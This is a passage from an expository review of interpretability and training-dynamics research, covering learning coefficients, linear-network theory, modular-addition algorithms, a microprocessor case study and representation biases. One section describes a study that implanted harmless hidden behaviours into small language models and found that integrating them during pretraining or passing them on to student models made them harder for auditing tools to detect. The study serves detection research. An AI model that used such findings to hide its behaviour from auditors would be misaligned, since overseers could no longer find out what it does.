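Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, tested the coefficient on Pythia language models, which have public checkpoints, at sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Coarse rounding should do little harm if the data leave the weights a lot of freedom. Over long stretches of training, the number of distinct weight values remaining at that threshold rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98), though the fits left out some checkpoints.

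The result bears on Lillicrap and Kording's claim that trained weights have no compact description, because it lets researchers estimate compactness at every checkpoint. But coarsely rounded weights are no easier for a person to read than the original weights. Urdshals and colleagues also warn that the estimates are sensitive to the sampling settings and probably differ from the true values.

A more direct test is to find a circuit by intervention and check whether the geometry of the loss identifies the same parts. Ji, Wang and Sun did this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters that had to choose the right closing bracket. They identified 26 components that carry out the task, then tracked all 144 of the model's attention heads and other main components through 154 training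 checkpoints.

When the loss became more sensitive to changes in a component's weights, the effect of removing that component tended to grow too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this came from a trend across the whole model, since the correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's removal effect with the model's median. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to the local learning coefficient, was more specific to each component. But changes in the count correlated with changes in the removal effect at only 0.09 for the 26 components of the circuit, against 0.47 for the rest. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by growing stronger in directions that the data already constrain, which doesn't increase the count.

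They also found that the usual sampling method was faulty at this scale. It moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was not measuring the neighbourhood of the trained weights. With their own sampling method, the coefficient ranked the finished model's components in much the same order as the effect of removing each one did, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on natural text containing brackets, where they had not identified the circuit.

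So far, researchers have mostly matched changes in the coefficient to events they already knew about, after training had finished. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition in advance. Until someone does, it is promising for choosing which checkpoints to examine, but it is doubtful whether it can identify what structure has formed.

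### When history is unavailable or unnecessary

Following a network through training requires copies saved along the way, called checkpoints. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that companies rarely share their models' checkpoints, even when they give some access to the internals, and that seeing more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Of the 25 BERT models in the correlation test, only five came with checkpoints, and those were too far apart to show the jumps. Companies could apply the method to their own models, but outsiders can apply it most easily to models like BERT and Pythia, and have to guess how far the results extend to the leading ones.

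Many questions about a network can be answered without its training history, as Saphra accepts. For example, earlier checkpoints would not change whether the result of swapping Texas for California is true. Researchers need the history to explain why a structure exists or to establish whether the network could have learned without it, and sometimes to trace an unexpected behaviour to particular fine-tuning data. The history can also help when an intervention on the finished model has more than one explanation, as the removal of BERT's grammar heads did.

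## How far training determines what a network learns

Researchers study saved checkpoints and take finished networks apart because they generally can't calculate what a network will learn from its training procedure and data alone. They can do most of that calculation for one very simple kind of network, but it is less clear how much of it applies to networks with practical uses.

### An exact solution for linear networks

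In a deep linear network, each unit passes on its weighted sum without applying a nonlinear function. If W₁ is the matrix of weights from the inputs to the hidden units, and W₂ the matrix from the hidden units to the outputs, then

output = W₂W₁x

A linear network with two layers of weights computes weighted sums of weighted sums, which are still weighted sums, so a single layer could produce the same outputs. But the extra layer changes how the network learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) solved the equations for training such networks and found long plateaus followed by rapid improvement, much like those in nonlinear networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, used such solutions to explain the order in which children learn concepts.

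The smallest case has one input, one hidden unit and one output. Let c be the weight into the hidden unit and d the weight out of it, so that the output is cdx. Suppose the inputs have an average square of 1, and let s be the average product of the input and the correct output. With a small learning rate, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

τ dc/dt = d(s − cd)

τ dd/dt = c(s − cd)

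Here t is training time and τ is a constant that sets its scale. The product a = cd measures how strongly the network has learned the association, and s is the value it should reach. If the two weights start out equal they stay equal, so c² and d² are both equal to a, and the product rule of calculus gives

τ da/dt = (c² + d²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first because a is small, fastest when a is half of s, and slow again as a approaches s. Starting from a₀, the association reaches half its final strength at

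t = (τ/2s) × ln(s/a₀ − 1)

With τ = 1 and a₀ = 0.001, an association of strength 3 in the two-layer network reaches half its full strength at about t = 1.33, and one of strength 1 does so at about t = 3.45. In a network with only one layer of weights, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and every association reaches half its full strength at about t = 0.69, whatever its strength. The order of learning therefore depends on the extra layer as well as on the data.

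Real data contain many associations. The singular value decomposition splits the correlations between inputs and outputs into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. If the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated, with equal variance) and the weights start small, the patterns hardly interfere with each other, and each one roughly follows the equation above.

Saxe and colleagues simulated a network that learned about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four items share one property, the two animals share another (they can move), the two plants share a third (roots), and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or having petals. Each item therefore has three properties, of which it shares two with the other member of its group and one with each member of the other group. The squares of the strengths follow from these counts. They are 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 for what all four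 items share, 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 for the difference between animals and plants, and 3 − 2 = 1 for the difference between two members of a group. Leaving out an overall scale factor, and using the same τ and a₀ as before, the timings are:

| Pattern | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|
| What all four share | 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary versus salmon | 1 | 3.45 |
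| Oak versus rose | 1 | 3.45 |

A network trained on the properties of plants and animals learns to separate the two groups before it separates canaries from salmon, and children also tend to learn broad distinctions first. The training procedure does not specify these categories. The network learns the broad distinction first because that distinction accounts for more of the properties in the data.

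The same formula predicts temporary mistakes. The network's estimate of whether a salmon can fly is the sum of contributions from the patterns. Once these are fully learned, the pattern common to all four items contributes ¼, the animal pattern ¼, and the canary–salmon pattern −½, so they cancel. The negative contribution arrives last, so the estimate rises to about 0.38, where 1 would mean that salmon can fly, before falling to 0. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children believing that worms have bones, a belief they can't have learned from direct experience.

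Saxe and colleagues can also predict whether a network will learn a category at all. Take a data set of Nₒ items and N_f features, in which Kₒ of the items tend to share K_f of the features. They define the coherence of this category as

C = SNR × KₒK_f / √(NₒN_f)

where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how much more common the features are inside the category than outside it. If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 features and an SNR of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features has a coherence of about 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 30 items and 30 features has a coherence of about 0.71, so the network misses it entirely.

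Lillicrap and Kording hoped for predictions like these, which use a short principle and a summary of the data to forecast what the network will learn and when. But the predictions hold only if the learning steps are small, the starting weights are small and balanced between the layers, and the inputs are close to uncorrelated. Saxe and colleagues warn that learning can go very differently in a network that already contains substantial knowledge, as is normal when engineers train an existing model further.

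Even under those conditions, the solution fixes the hidden activity only up to a rotation. It determines how similar the activity is for any two items, but not which units respond to what. Someone could calculate in advance that some direction in the hidden layer will separate animals from plants, and roughly when during training this will happen. The random starting weights determine whether one unit or a combination of many represents that separation.

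### Networks with different architectures

Few exact results exist for large nonlinear networks, so Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, look for behaviour that does not depend on a network's architecture. They follow just two inputs through training, treating everything before a chosen hidden layer as one smooth function and everything after it as another. They assume the network is flexible enough for gradient descent to adjust both functions freely near the two inputs.

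Three quantities then describe the whole course of learning: the distance between the two hidden patterns, the distance between the two outputs, and a measure of how well the outputs line up with their targets. The architecture affects the equations only through two constants, the effective learning rates before and after the hidden layer.

To test this, van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 20 layers of 500 units on two inputs, then repeated the training with different patterns of connection and different nonlinear functions. Once they had fitted the two constants for each network, the equations matched all three curves well. Fitting the constants requires a training run, so this is not yet a prediction from the recipe. In a harder test, they fitted the constants on one pair of inputs and targets and used them to predict how far apart the hidden patterns would end up for other pairs.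 When the weights start small, the theory gives

(hidden distance)² = k × (distance between inputs) × (distance between targets)

where k depends on the ratio of the two effective learning rates. The trained networks behaved similarly. If two photographs have the same label, the distance between their targets is zero, so their hidden patterns should merge.

If the weights start large, the final distance depends on the inputs and the random starting weights instead, and the labels hardly affect it. The size of the starting weights, which the programmer chooses, therefore largely determines whether the hidden layer comes to reflect the task. Researchers call learning with large starting weights "lazy" because the hidden activity changes little. Some of the strongest mathematical results about training assume lazy learning, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) cautions that these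 results may explain why training succeeds without explaining how features form.

Van Rossem and Saxe's theory fails for small networks. They trained networks on four inputs, each defined by two yes-or-no properties, to answer "yes" if exactly one property was present. The theory implies that inputs with the same answer should merge in the hidden layer. Both pairs merged in a 20-layer network, but only one pair merged in a two-layer network, which was not flexible enough to meet the theory's assumption. Even in the 20-layer network, the theory was accurate only for the later layers.

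For the first 100 images in a set of handwritten digits, the predicted and observed distances between images had a correlation of 0.70, averaged over 50 training runs. Excluding pairs of images of the same digit reduced the correlation to 0.51. Van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend the theory to larger data sets, because it treats two inputs as if no others influenced them.

### The same outputs from different hidden activity

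A network's outputs reveal less about its hidden layer than one might expect. Suppose a linear network has two inputs. The first is 1 for animals and −1 for plants, and the second is 1 for yellow things and −1 for everything else. The network's task is simply to output the same two numbers. A canary is (1, 1), a salmon (1, −1), a sunflower (−1, 1) and an oak (−1, −1). Let W₁ be any invertible 2 × 2 matrix Q, and let W₂ be its inverse. The two cancel, and every output is correct:

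W₂W₁ = Q⁻¹Q = I

For example, with a semicolon between the rows,

Q = [3 0; 0 1] and Q⁻¹ = [1/3 0; 0 1]

The hidden activity is then (3, 1) for the canary, (3, −1) for the salmon and (−3, 1) for the sunflower. The canary is three times as far from the sunflower as from the salmon. Exchanging the 3 and the 1 makes the canary three times as far from the salmon as from the sunflower, without changing any output.

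| Q | Canary–salmon distance | Canary–sunflower distance | Cost of noise in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3 0; 0 1] | 2 | 6 | 41.1 |
| [1 0; 0 3] | 6 | 2 | 41.1 |
| [1 1; 0 1] | 2.8 | 2 | 15 |
| [0.71 0; 0 0.71] | 1.4 | 1.4 | 8 |

With the matrix in the third row, the first hidden unit has an activity of 2 for the canary, 0 for the salmon and the sunflower, and −2 for the oak. A researcher might well call this unit a canary detector, although canaries have no special role in the task.

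Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out all the pairs of weight matrices that solve a given task in a two-layer linear network. For one task, placing items in a hierarchy, they chose a solution in which the hidden activity for the items formed the shape of an elephant when plotted. The network still placed every item correctly. They then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units to read handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 of the images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

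This freedom can mislead researchers who compare two systems by their hidden activity. In representational similarity analysis, they check whether both systems treat the same pairs of inputs as alike. Braun and colleagues gradually moved linear networks from one solution of a task to another. For the most flexible solutions, the similarity scores fluctuated unpredictably even though the outputs stayed the same. A linear decoder trained on the initial hidden activity also soon stopped working. Another common method measures how well one system's activity predicts the other's, and its results depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and much less on whether both computed the same function.

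Ordinary training doesn't produce an elephant, however, and Braun and colleagues had to search for one deliberately. Their result shows that a task does not determine hidden activity, but training still may. In Saxe and colleagues' solution, small starting weights keep Q close to a rotation, and a rotation leaves all distances unchanged. Someone who knows that a linear network started from small weights can therefore calculate which items produce similar activity in its hidden layer, which the outputs alone would not reveal. The calculation gives the geometry of the layer but not the activity of single units.

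Braun and colleagues identified another influence that narrows the possibilities, which is random noise in the weights. If the noise in each layer is scaled suitably, the extra error it causes is proportional to

(sum of squared hidden activities) + (sum of squared weights in W₂)

Hidden activity multiplies any error in W₂, and W₂ multiplies any error from W₁, so errors in the weights do more damage when either hidden activity or W₂ is large. The last column of the table gives the sum of the two for the four items. The lowest possible value is 8, and only the matrix in the last row and its rotations or reflections reach it. In all of them, the canary is equally far from the salmon and the sunflower. The rows do not differ in how much damage input noise does or in performance on new examples, because both depend only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every row.

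The experiments with nonlinear networks mostly agreed. Braun and colleagues rescaled units, duplicated them or added useless ones without changing the networks' outputs. Noise in the weights then harmed the altered networks more than the originals, though the harm was smaller with duplicated units because their errors partly averaged out. They suggest that a need to tolerate such noise might lead brains and artificial networks to similar representations. Even if it does, researchers would need evidence of that pressure before inferring a shared function from a shared geometry.

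### Two ways to add on a clock

Linear networks have a continuous range of solutions that differ only in their geometry. Solutions in nonlinear networks may also differ in the algorithm they use. The best-known case is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network built like a one-layer language model but trained only to add numbers modulo 113. It had memorised its training sums early on and only much later begun to get new sums right. They found that it places each number on a circle. For a number a out of n, the angle is

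α = 360° × k × a/n

where k is a whole number that says how many times the numbers go round the circle. If β is the angle for the second number, the model combines the two with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

It then gives each possible answer, with angle γ, a score of cos(α + β − γ), which is highest when the answer is correct. On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

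With 113 numbers, a single circle gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours about 0.998, a difference that barely separates them. The model therefore adds the scores for several values of k. Nanda and colleagues checked their account by removing parts of the model's activity, and found that the model depended on the waves they had identified.

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues described a different algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They named Nanda's version the Clock. In the Pizza, the network does not add the angles but takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle:

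midpoint = cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

On the 12-hour clock, 9 + 5, 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 all equal 2. The midpoints of these pairs lie at different distances from the centre, but all on the straight line that runs through 1 o'clock and 7 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the lines cut the circle like a pizza. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. Its scores have the form

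|cos((α − β)/2)| × cos(α + β − γ)

The first factor is the weak point of this method. Since 10 and 4 are opposite each other on the clock, their midpoint is the centre, which lies on every line and so doesn't indicate the answer. For such pairs, the network has to rely on circles with other values of k. Researchers can also tell the algorithms apart by checking whether the network's confidence depends on the difference between the two numbers, as it does in the Pizza but not in the Clock.

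Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's settings or starting weights could switch it from one algorithm to the other, even with the same training data. Some networks ran both in parallel. Knowing that a small network was trained on modular addition is therefore not enough to tell which algorithm it learned. Networks trained to navigate are similarly sensitive, and only some of them develop units like the grid cells in a rat's brain.

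McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the two algorithms are versions of one. They relate it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, the units that share a value of k narrow the answer to a set of candidates spaced around the circle, and only the correct answer appears in the sets for every value of k. Because 113 has no divisors other than 1 and itself, these sets are approximate rather than exact.

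If they are right, how well people can predict what a network learns depends on the level of detail. Networks trained on this task learn the same general strategy, but they can differ in the values of k, in how they combine the two numbers and in what each unit does. These differences matter because the Pizza makes different errors from the Clock if a researcher removes all but one value of k, so predicting the effect of an intervention requires knowing which version the network uses.

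### The same behaviour, trained in by different methods

Language models are far too large for calculations like these. But researchers can still ask whether the way a behaviour gets into a model affects how easily they can find it. They often test their tools on "model organisms", models deliberately trained to behave oddly. For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 of them from two small language models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B. They used three harmless behaviours: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and bringing up submarines in military conversations.

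They trained each behaviour in by seven methods. Six came from using three kinds of training after the original training had finished, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data:

- Transcripts, in which the model imitates conversations that show the behaviour.
- Documents, in which it reads news articles, advertisements and other texts that convey the behaviour indirectly.
- Preference training, in which it learns to favour one of two answers, the favoured one showing the behaviour.

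In the seventh method, integrated preference training, they repeated a stage of OLMo's original training with some of the data altered to favour the behaviour. This is closer to how a model might develop such a behaviour without anyone intending it. They also trained 96 fresh models, called "students", each to imitate the output of a model that already had the behaviour or had been instructed to show it.

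A model that shows a behaviour more often might be easier to read for that reason alone, so Szablewski and colleagues matched the rates. For example, nearly all the cake models stated the false facts in between 23% and 31% of their answers about baking. The researchers then looked for signs of the behaviour in the models' activity on prompts that had nothing to do with it. Their most successful tool was the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activity. A separate model, which did not know what to look for, read its answers and guessed the behaviour. On average, the guesses were right this often:

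| Models | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Directly trained, all methods | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, integrated preference training only | 10.8% |
| Students, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of models trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given preference training | 5.6% |

Adding a behaviour after the original training usually made it easier to find than integrating it into that training. With activation oracles and with steering, which involves amplifying the change in a model's activity and examining the resulting text, the integrated models had roughly the lowest or second-lowest scores for every behaviour and both base models. But the rankings varied by behaviour and sometimes by base model, so no single training method reliably made behaviours easiest to find. The pattern even reversed for Italian food with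 the logit lens, a simpler tool that translates activity directly into likely words.

Other details of training had effects that would have been hard to guess. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding unrelated data clearly lowered the success rate twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times, although many researchers expect such data to hide a behaviour. Submarine models were harder to read when another model had written the training examples than when the examples came from existing collections. Changing the order of the examples had little effect, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on the cake models, which were hard to read in any case.

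One proposed explanation for why the students were so hard to interpret is the style of their training data. Specially written data have an unnatural style, which a model may acquire along with the behaviour, whereas a student learns the behaviour only from the teacher's ordinary answers. If so, tools that performed well on earlier model organisms may partly have detected traces of the artificial data, and their success with deliberately planted behaviours would be a poor guide to how well they detect behaviours that arise by accident.

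These are small models with trivial quirks, and a low score shows only that particular tools failed, not that the behaviour has no readable basis in the model. The tools also depended heavily on comparing the model with a copy from before the behaviour was added. When Szablewski and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to 12 Gemma models using unrelated prompts, only one scored above the level expected from noise, and only barely. An earlier copy of the model was more useful than a description of the training method, which is another reason to save checkpoints.

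### What a known recipe predicts

People can fully specify and run a training recipe, but how well they can predict its results depends on what they want to know. From a summary of the data, they can sometimes calculate which distinctions a network will learn first and which inputs it will treat as alike. These predictions are exact for linear networks, approximate for small nonlinear ones and mostly unavailable for language models. In the cases here, researchers knew the training recipe from the start, but they examined the trained networks to find out which unit responds to what, whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and how well a tool would detect a planted behaviour.

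Neuroscientists who discovered the brain's learning rule would probably gain the same kind of knowledge. They might be able to predict that an animal will learn to tell broad categories apart before fine ones, or that its cells will respond similarly to things that call for the same action. But their predictions would be less reliable than those for linear networks, because the exact solutions require learning to start from near-total ignorance, and an animal's learning seldom does.

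## What analyses of representations miss in systems we already understand

Researchers can rarely work out what a neural network has learned from how it was trained, so they have to analyse the network itself, as neuroscientists analyse brains. Neuroscientists can seldom check whether such an analysis is right, because nobody knows the answer in advance. But they can test their methods on a machine that people already understand.

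### A processor running Donkey Kong

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) studies the MOS 6502, a chip used in home computers and game consoles of the 1970s and 1980s. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring map, so they could record the activity of every transistor and disable any one of them. The three "behaviours" they examined were starting up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

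Students of electrical engineering learn how such a chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. A circuit called an adder does the sum. The adder is made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to a description like this.

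They began with the equivalent of brain lesions. They forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame:

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | About 1,565 |

Every transistor in the chip helps with simple operations that any program can use. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that subtracts two numbers before its first frame. Breaking a transistor that the chip needs only for subtraction would then stop Donkey Kong but not the other two games, though a fourth game might need that transistor too. Someone who knew nothing about computers might conclude from such results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

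The other analyses also gave results that looked meaningful:

| Analysis | Result | What is known about the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | There is only one physical type |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the picture | A few respond strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones examined do not directly control brightness |
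| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing which regions influence which | Some correct links, some false or missing ones | The true connections are known |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

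For the fourth analysis, Jonas and Kording used Granger causality, which counts one region as influencing another if its past activity improves predictions of the other's future activity. The method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which also stores data. But for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers, and for Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently.

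More data would not have solved these problems, since Jonas and Kording already had a complete wiring map and as many recordings as they wanted. They think they would have done better with experiments that isolated a single computation, such as breaking transistors while the chip repeated one sum. Knowing what to look for would also have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

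Full access to a system is therefore not enough to explain it. Engineers understand this chip because its designers planned and named the parts between the transistors and the games. Nobody did this for a network's features and circuits.

### Whether a chip is a fair test

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too readily from a processor to a brain. A small team designed the chip in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and a typical neuron has thousands of times as many inputs as a transistor. But they argue that the chip should be the easier case, because it is small, has one kind of part and does exactly the same thing every time. If a method fails there, they see little reason to trust it on a brain.

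A processor also differs from a trained network in where task-specific information is stored. The instructions for Donkey Kong are in memory, outside the chip, and every program uses the same adder. A network's information about its task is in its weights. Bau and colleagues learned something useful about how their classifier recognised ski resorts by removing units, though it helped that they had already matched the units with concepts. The chip experiment is therefore good evidence that lesions can mislead, but not that they usually do.

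In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes testing these tools on trained networks instead. The networks' units add up weighted inputs, much as neurons do, and some networks predict the activity of real neurons well. Researchers also have full access to the networks, so they cannot attribute a failed analysis to activity they did not record.

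Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which might seem to make it useless for checking an answer. Lindsay considers this an advantage. Researchers who know the answer may steer an analysis towards it without noticing, and they may design methods that find only the kinds of mechanism they expect. She would judge a method by whether it leads to predictions that further experiments confirm, and she distinguishes four outcomes:

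1. The results are empty or impossible to interpret.
2. They suggest an idea, but one too vague to test.
3. They suggest a definite experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the idea.

She imagines, for example, a network that reads handwritten digits despite several kinds of visual noise. Researchers use demixed principal component analysis to try to separate the activity that reflects the digit from the activity that reflects the noise. If they succeed, they remove the noise-related activity. The network should then read the digits more accurately if they have identified that activity correctly.

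Lindsay recommends choosing methods and networks beforehand and publishing every result, because journals rarely report analyses that revealed nothing. She also accepts that some methods, such as those for studying oscillations or random variation between trials, don't suit ordinary artificial networks.

Her proposal also bears on Lillicrap and Kording's argument. She thinks people should be able to find a description of a network that is shorter than a list of its weights. But she says that if many methods fail on many networks, neuroscientists should take that as evidence about their own prospects.

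A method whose prediction is confirmed has found something real, but it may still have missed something important. To test for omissions, researchers need a trained network whose full task they know.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks of this kind. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones, and the network had to give two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer was the value of one digit in the list. The hard answer was "yes" if an odd number of four other digits were 1. The remaining 27 digits were irrelevant. After training, the networks got both answers right every time on new lists.

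The researchers then measured how much of the activity in the last hidden layer each feature accounted for. They used the feature's value to predict the activity of every unit and calculated

share of variance = 1 − (average squared prediction error) / (total variance of the activity)

In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues report that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%, even though each feature determined one output at that point.

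A feature's share of the variance can be a misleading guide to how much a network uses it. Suppose a hidden layer has two units. The first is 3 when the easy answer is "yes" and −3 when it is "no". The second is 1 or −1, depending on the hard answer. If all combinations are equally common, the variances are 9 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 90% of the total. The output still gets both answers right, because it depends only on whether each unit is above zero.

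Principal component analysis finds the directions in which activity varies most, and researchers often plot or keep only the first few. In this example, the first component is the easy unit, so anyone who looked only at that component would miss the hard feature. Lampinen and colleagues found the same problem in a trained network. When they kept only the top two components, the network still got every easy answer right, but its hard answers were no better than chance until they kept at least four. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in even later components.

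Representational similarity analysis is affected because it compares the distances between activity patterns. In the invented example, two inputs that differ only in the easy answer are 6 apart, and two that differ only in the hard answer are 2 apart. If they differ in both, the distance is √(6² + 2²) ≈ 6.3. Now compare this network with two others, one that has only the easy unit and one that has only the hard unit:

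| Inputs differ in | Both features | Easy feature only | Hard feature only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard answer | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Easy answer | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Both answers | 6.3 | 6 | 2 |

The distances in the first network correlate at 0.998 with those in the easy-only network and at −0.44 with those in the hard-only network. These correlations would suggest that the first network does the easy task and nothing like the hard one. If both features were equally strong, both correlations would be 0.5.

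The trained networks gave similar results. A network that computed both features looked much like one that computed only the easy feature. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more like networks trained on easier features than like others trained on the same hard ones. Ordinary training produced this misleading hidden activity, whereas Braun and colleagues had to search for weights that would produce it.

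A feature that accounts for little of the variance can still be important. Lampinen and colleagues calculated the difference between a network's average activity when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added multiples of that difference to the network's activity or subtracted them from it. They could reverse every hard answer without changing any easy one, and vice versa. Reversing the hard answers took a smaller change, just as the hard unit in the example has to move by only 2 to change sides, while the easy unit has to move by 6.

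They suspect that sparse autoencoders neglect weak features too, because the training objective rewards accurate reconstruction. A short calculation supports this. Suppose a feature adds a length ℓ to the activity, at right angles to everything else. If the autoencoder represents it with length a, the feature adds the following to the loss:

(ℓ − a)² + λa

This is smallest when a = ℓ − λ/2. If ℓ is less than λ/2, the best choice is a = 0, so training favours leaving the feature out, however much the network depends on it.

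### Why the hard feature is faint

One cause is the order of learning, because features learned early tend to take up more of the activity, and the networks learned the easy feature almost at once. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. When they trained a network on both together, the easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned that feature well, especially while it was learning the hard one. Training history therefore helps to explain differences in strength that no one could have predicted from the network's answers alone.

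The other cause is that there are several ways to encode a hard feature. The simplest case is a network that has to answer "yes" if exactly one of two inputs, X and Y, is 1. It could use one unit for "at least one is 1" and another for "both are 1", then subtract the second from the first. Or it could use one unit for "only X is 1" and another for "only Y is 1", then add them:

| X, Y | Correct answer | At least one, both | Only X, only Y |
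|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | No | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | No | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both methods always give the right answer. But the first pair of units responds identically to (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the second pair distinguishes them and responds identically to (0, 0) and (1, 1). Neither pair's activity can be converted into the other's, because each loses information that the other keeps. Two networks can therefore compute the same hard feature and still look different in a similarity analysis.

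The answer also accounts for only a third of the variance in either pair, even though the units do nothing except compute it. The rest reflects intermediate steps. To include such steps, Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variance that any pattern of the hard feature's inputs could explain. The gap remained when the network learned both features together, but disappeared when it learned the hard feature first. In some of those cases, the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

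Other details of training also affect how much variance a feature takes up. A feature present in 10% of the training examples took up less than an equally difficult one present in half of them. In language-like tasks, features that the network had to output earlier usually took up more.

The bias sometimes favours the harder feature. One common type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some small networks also slightly favoured harder features when trained with a particular optimizer together with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that every hard feature is stronger than it looks.

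If brains have similar biases, scores that compare them with networks may mostly reflect the simplest features. Lampinen and colleagues raise this only as a possibility, since brains probably learn by different rules and have to save energy. Ignoring variance and treating every dimension equally would not solve the problem. In their simple network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the answers, so such a method would mostly measure noise.

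### Calculating with encrypted numbers

Their most extreme example is homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them. Real schemes are complicated, but addition on a 12-hour clock shows the idea. Adding a secret random number to each number hides it. With secrets of 7 and 10, the number 9 becomes 4 and the number 5 becomes 3. The computer adds the encrypted numbers and gets 7. Someone who knows the secrets subtracts both secrets from that sum and gets 2, the correct answer to 9 + 5 on a clock.

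If every number is encrypted with a new random secret, the encrypted 4 is equally likely to stand for any number. No decoder could recover the 9 from it, yet the calculation depends on the 4. An experimenter could discover this by intervening. Changing the 4 to a 5 would change the final answer from 2 to 3, so the experimenter could tell that the number mattered without knowing what it stood for.

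Fully homomorphic encryption shows that a system can compute with information that nobody can read from its activity, but not that brains or trained networks do so. It is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the need for efficiency may push learning systems towards simpler formats.

They doubt that analysing representations will lead to a complete understanding, because researchers may keep studying the features that are easiest to detect and overlook the others. But they do not conclude that researchers should stop these analyses. The easy feature does control half of the network's answers, and networks that look alike because they share an easy feature do share part of their computation.

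Experiments do not remove this danger, because researchers usually intervene on features that their analyses have already found. Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as fully as possible and then checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their network, a researcher would soon notice that changing the easy feature never affected the second answer, and would know to look for other features.

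### From present to used

The hard feature was easy to overlook even though the network used it. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that a system uses information because they can find it there. Hu and colleagues describe a study of human vision in which an object's category could be decoded from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. They also cite evidence that language models encode grammatical properties their task does not require, and that how accurately a property can be decoded is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

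They argue that researchers should support each step towards a mechanism with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The information is present | A decoder can recover it |
| The system uses it | Changing it changes later activity or behaviour |
| A part plays a particular role | The changes fit that role and not other plausible ones |
| The parts work together in a particular way | Interventions on different parts show which ones depend on which |

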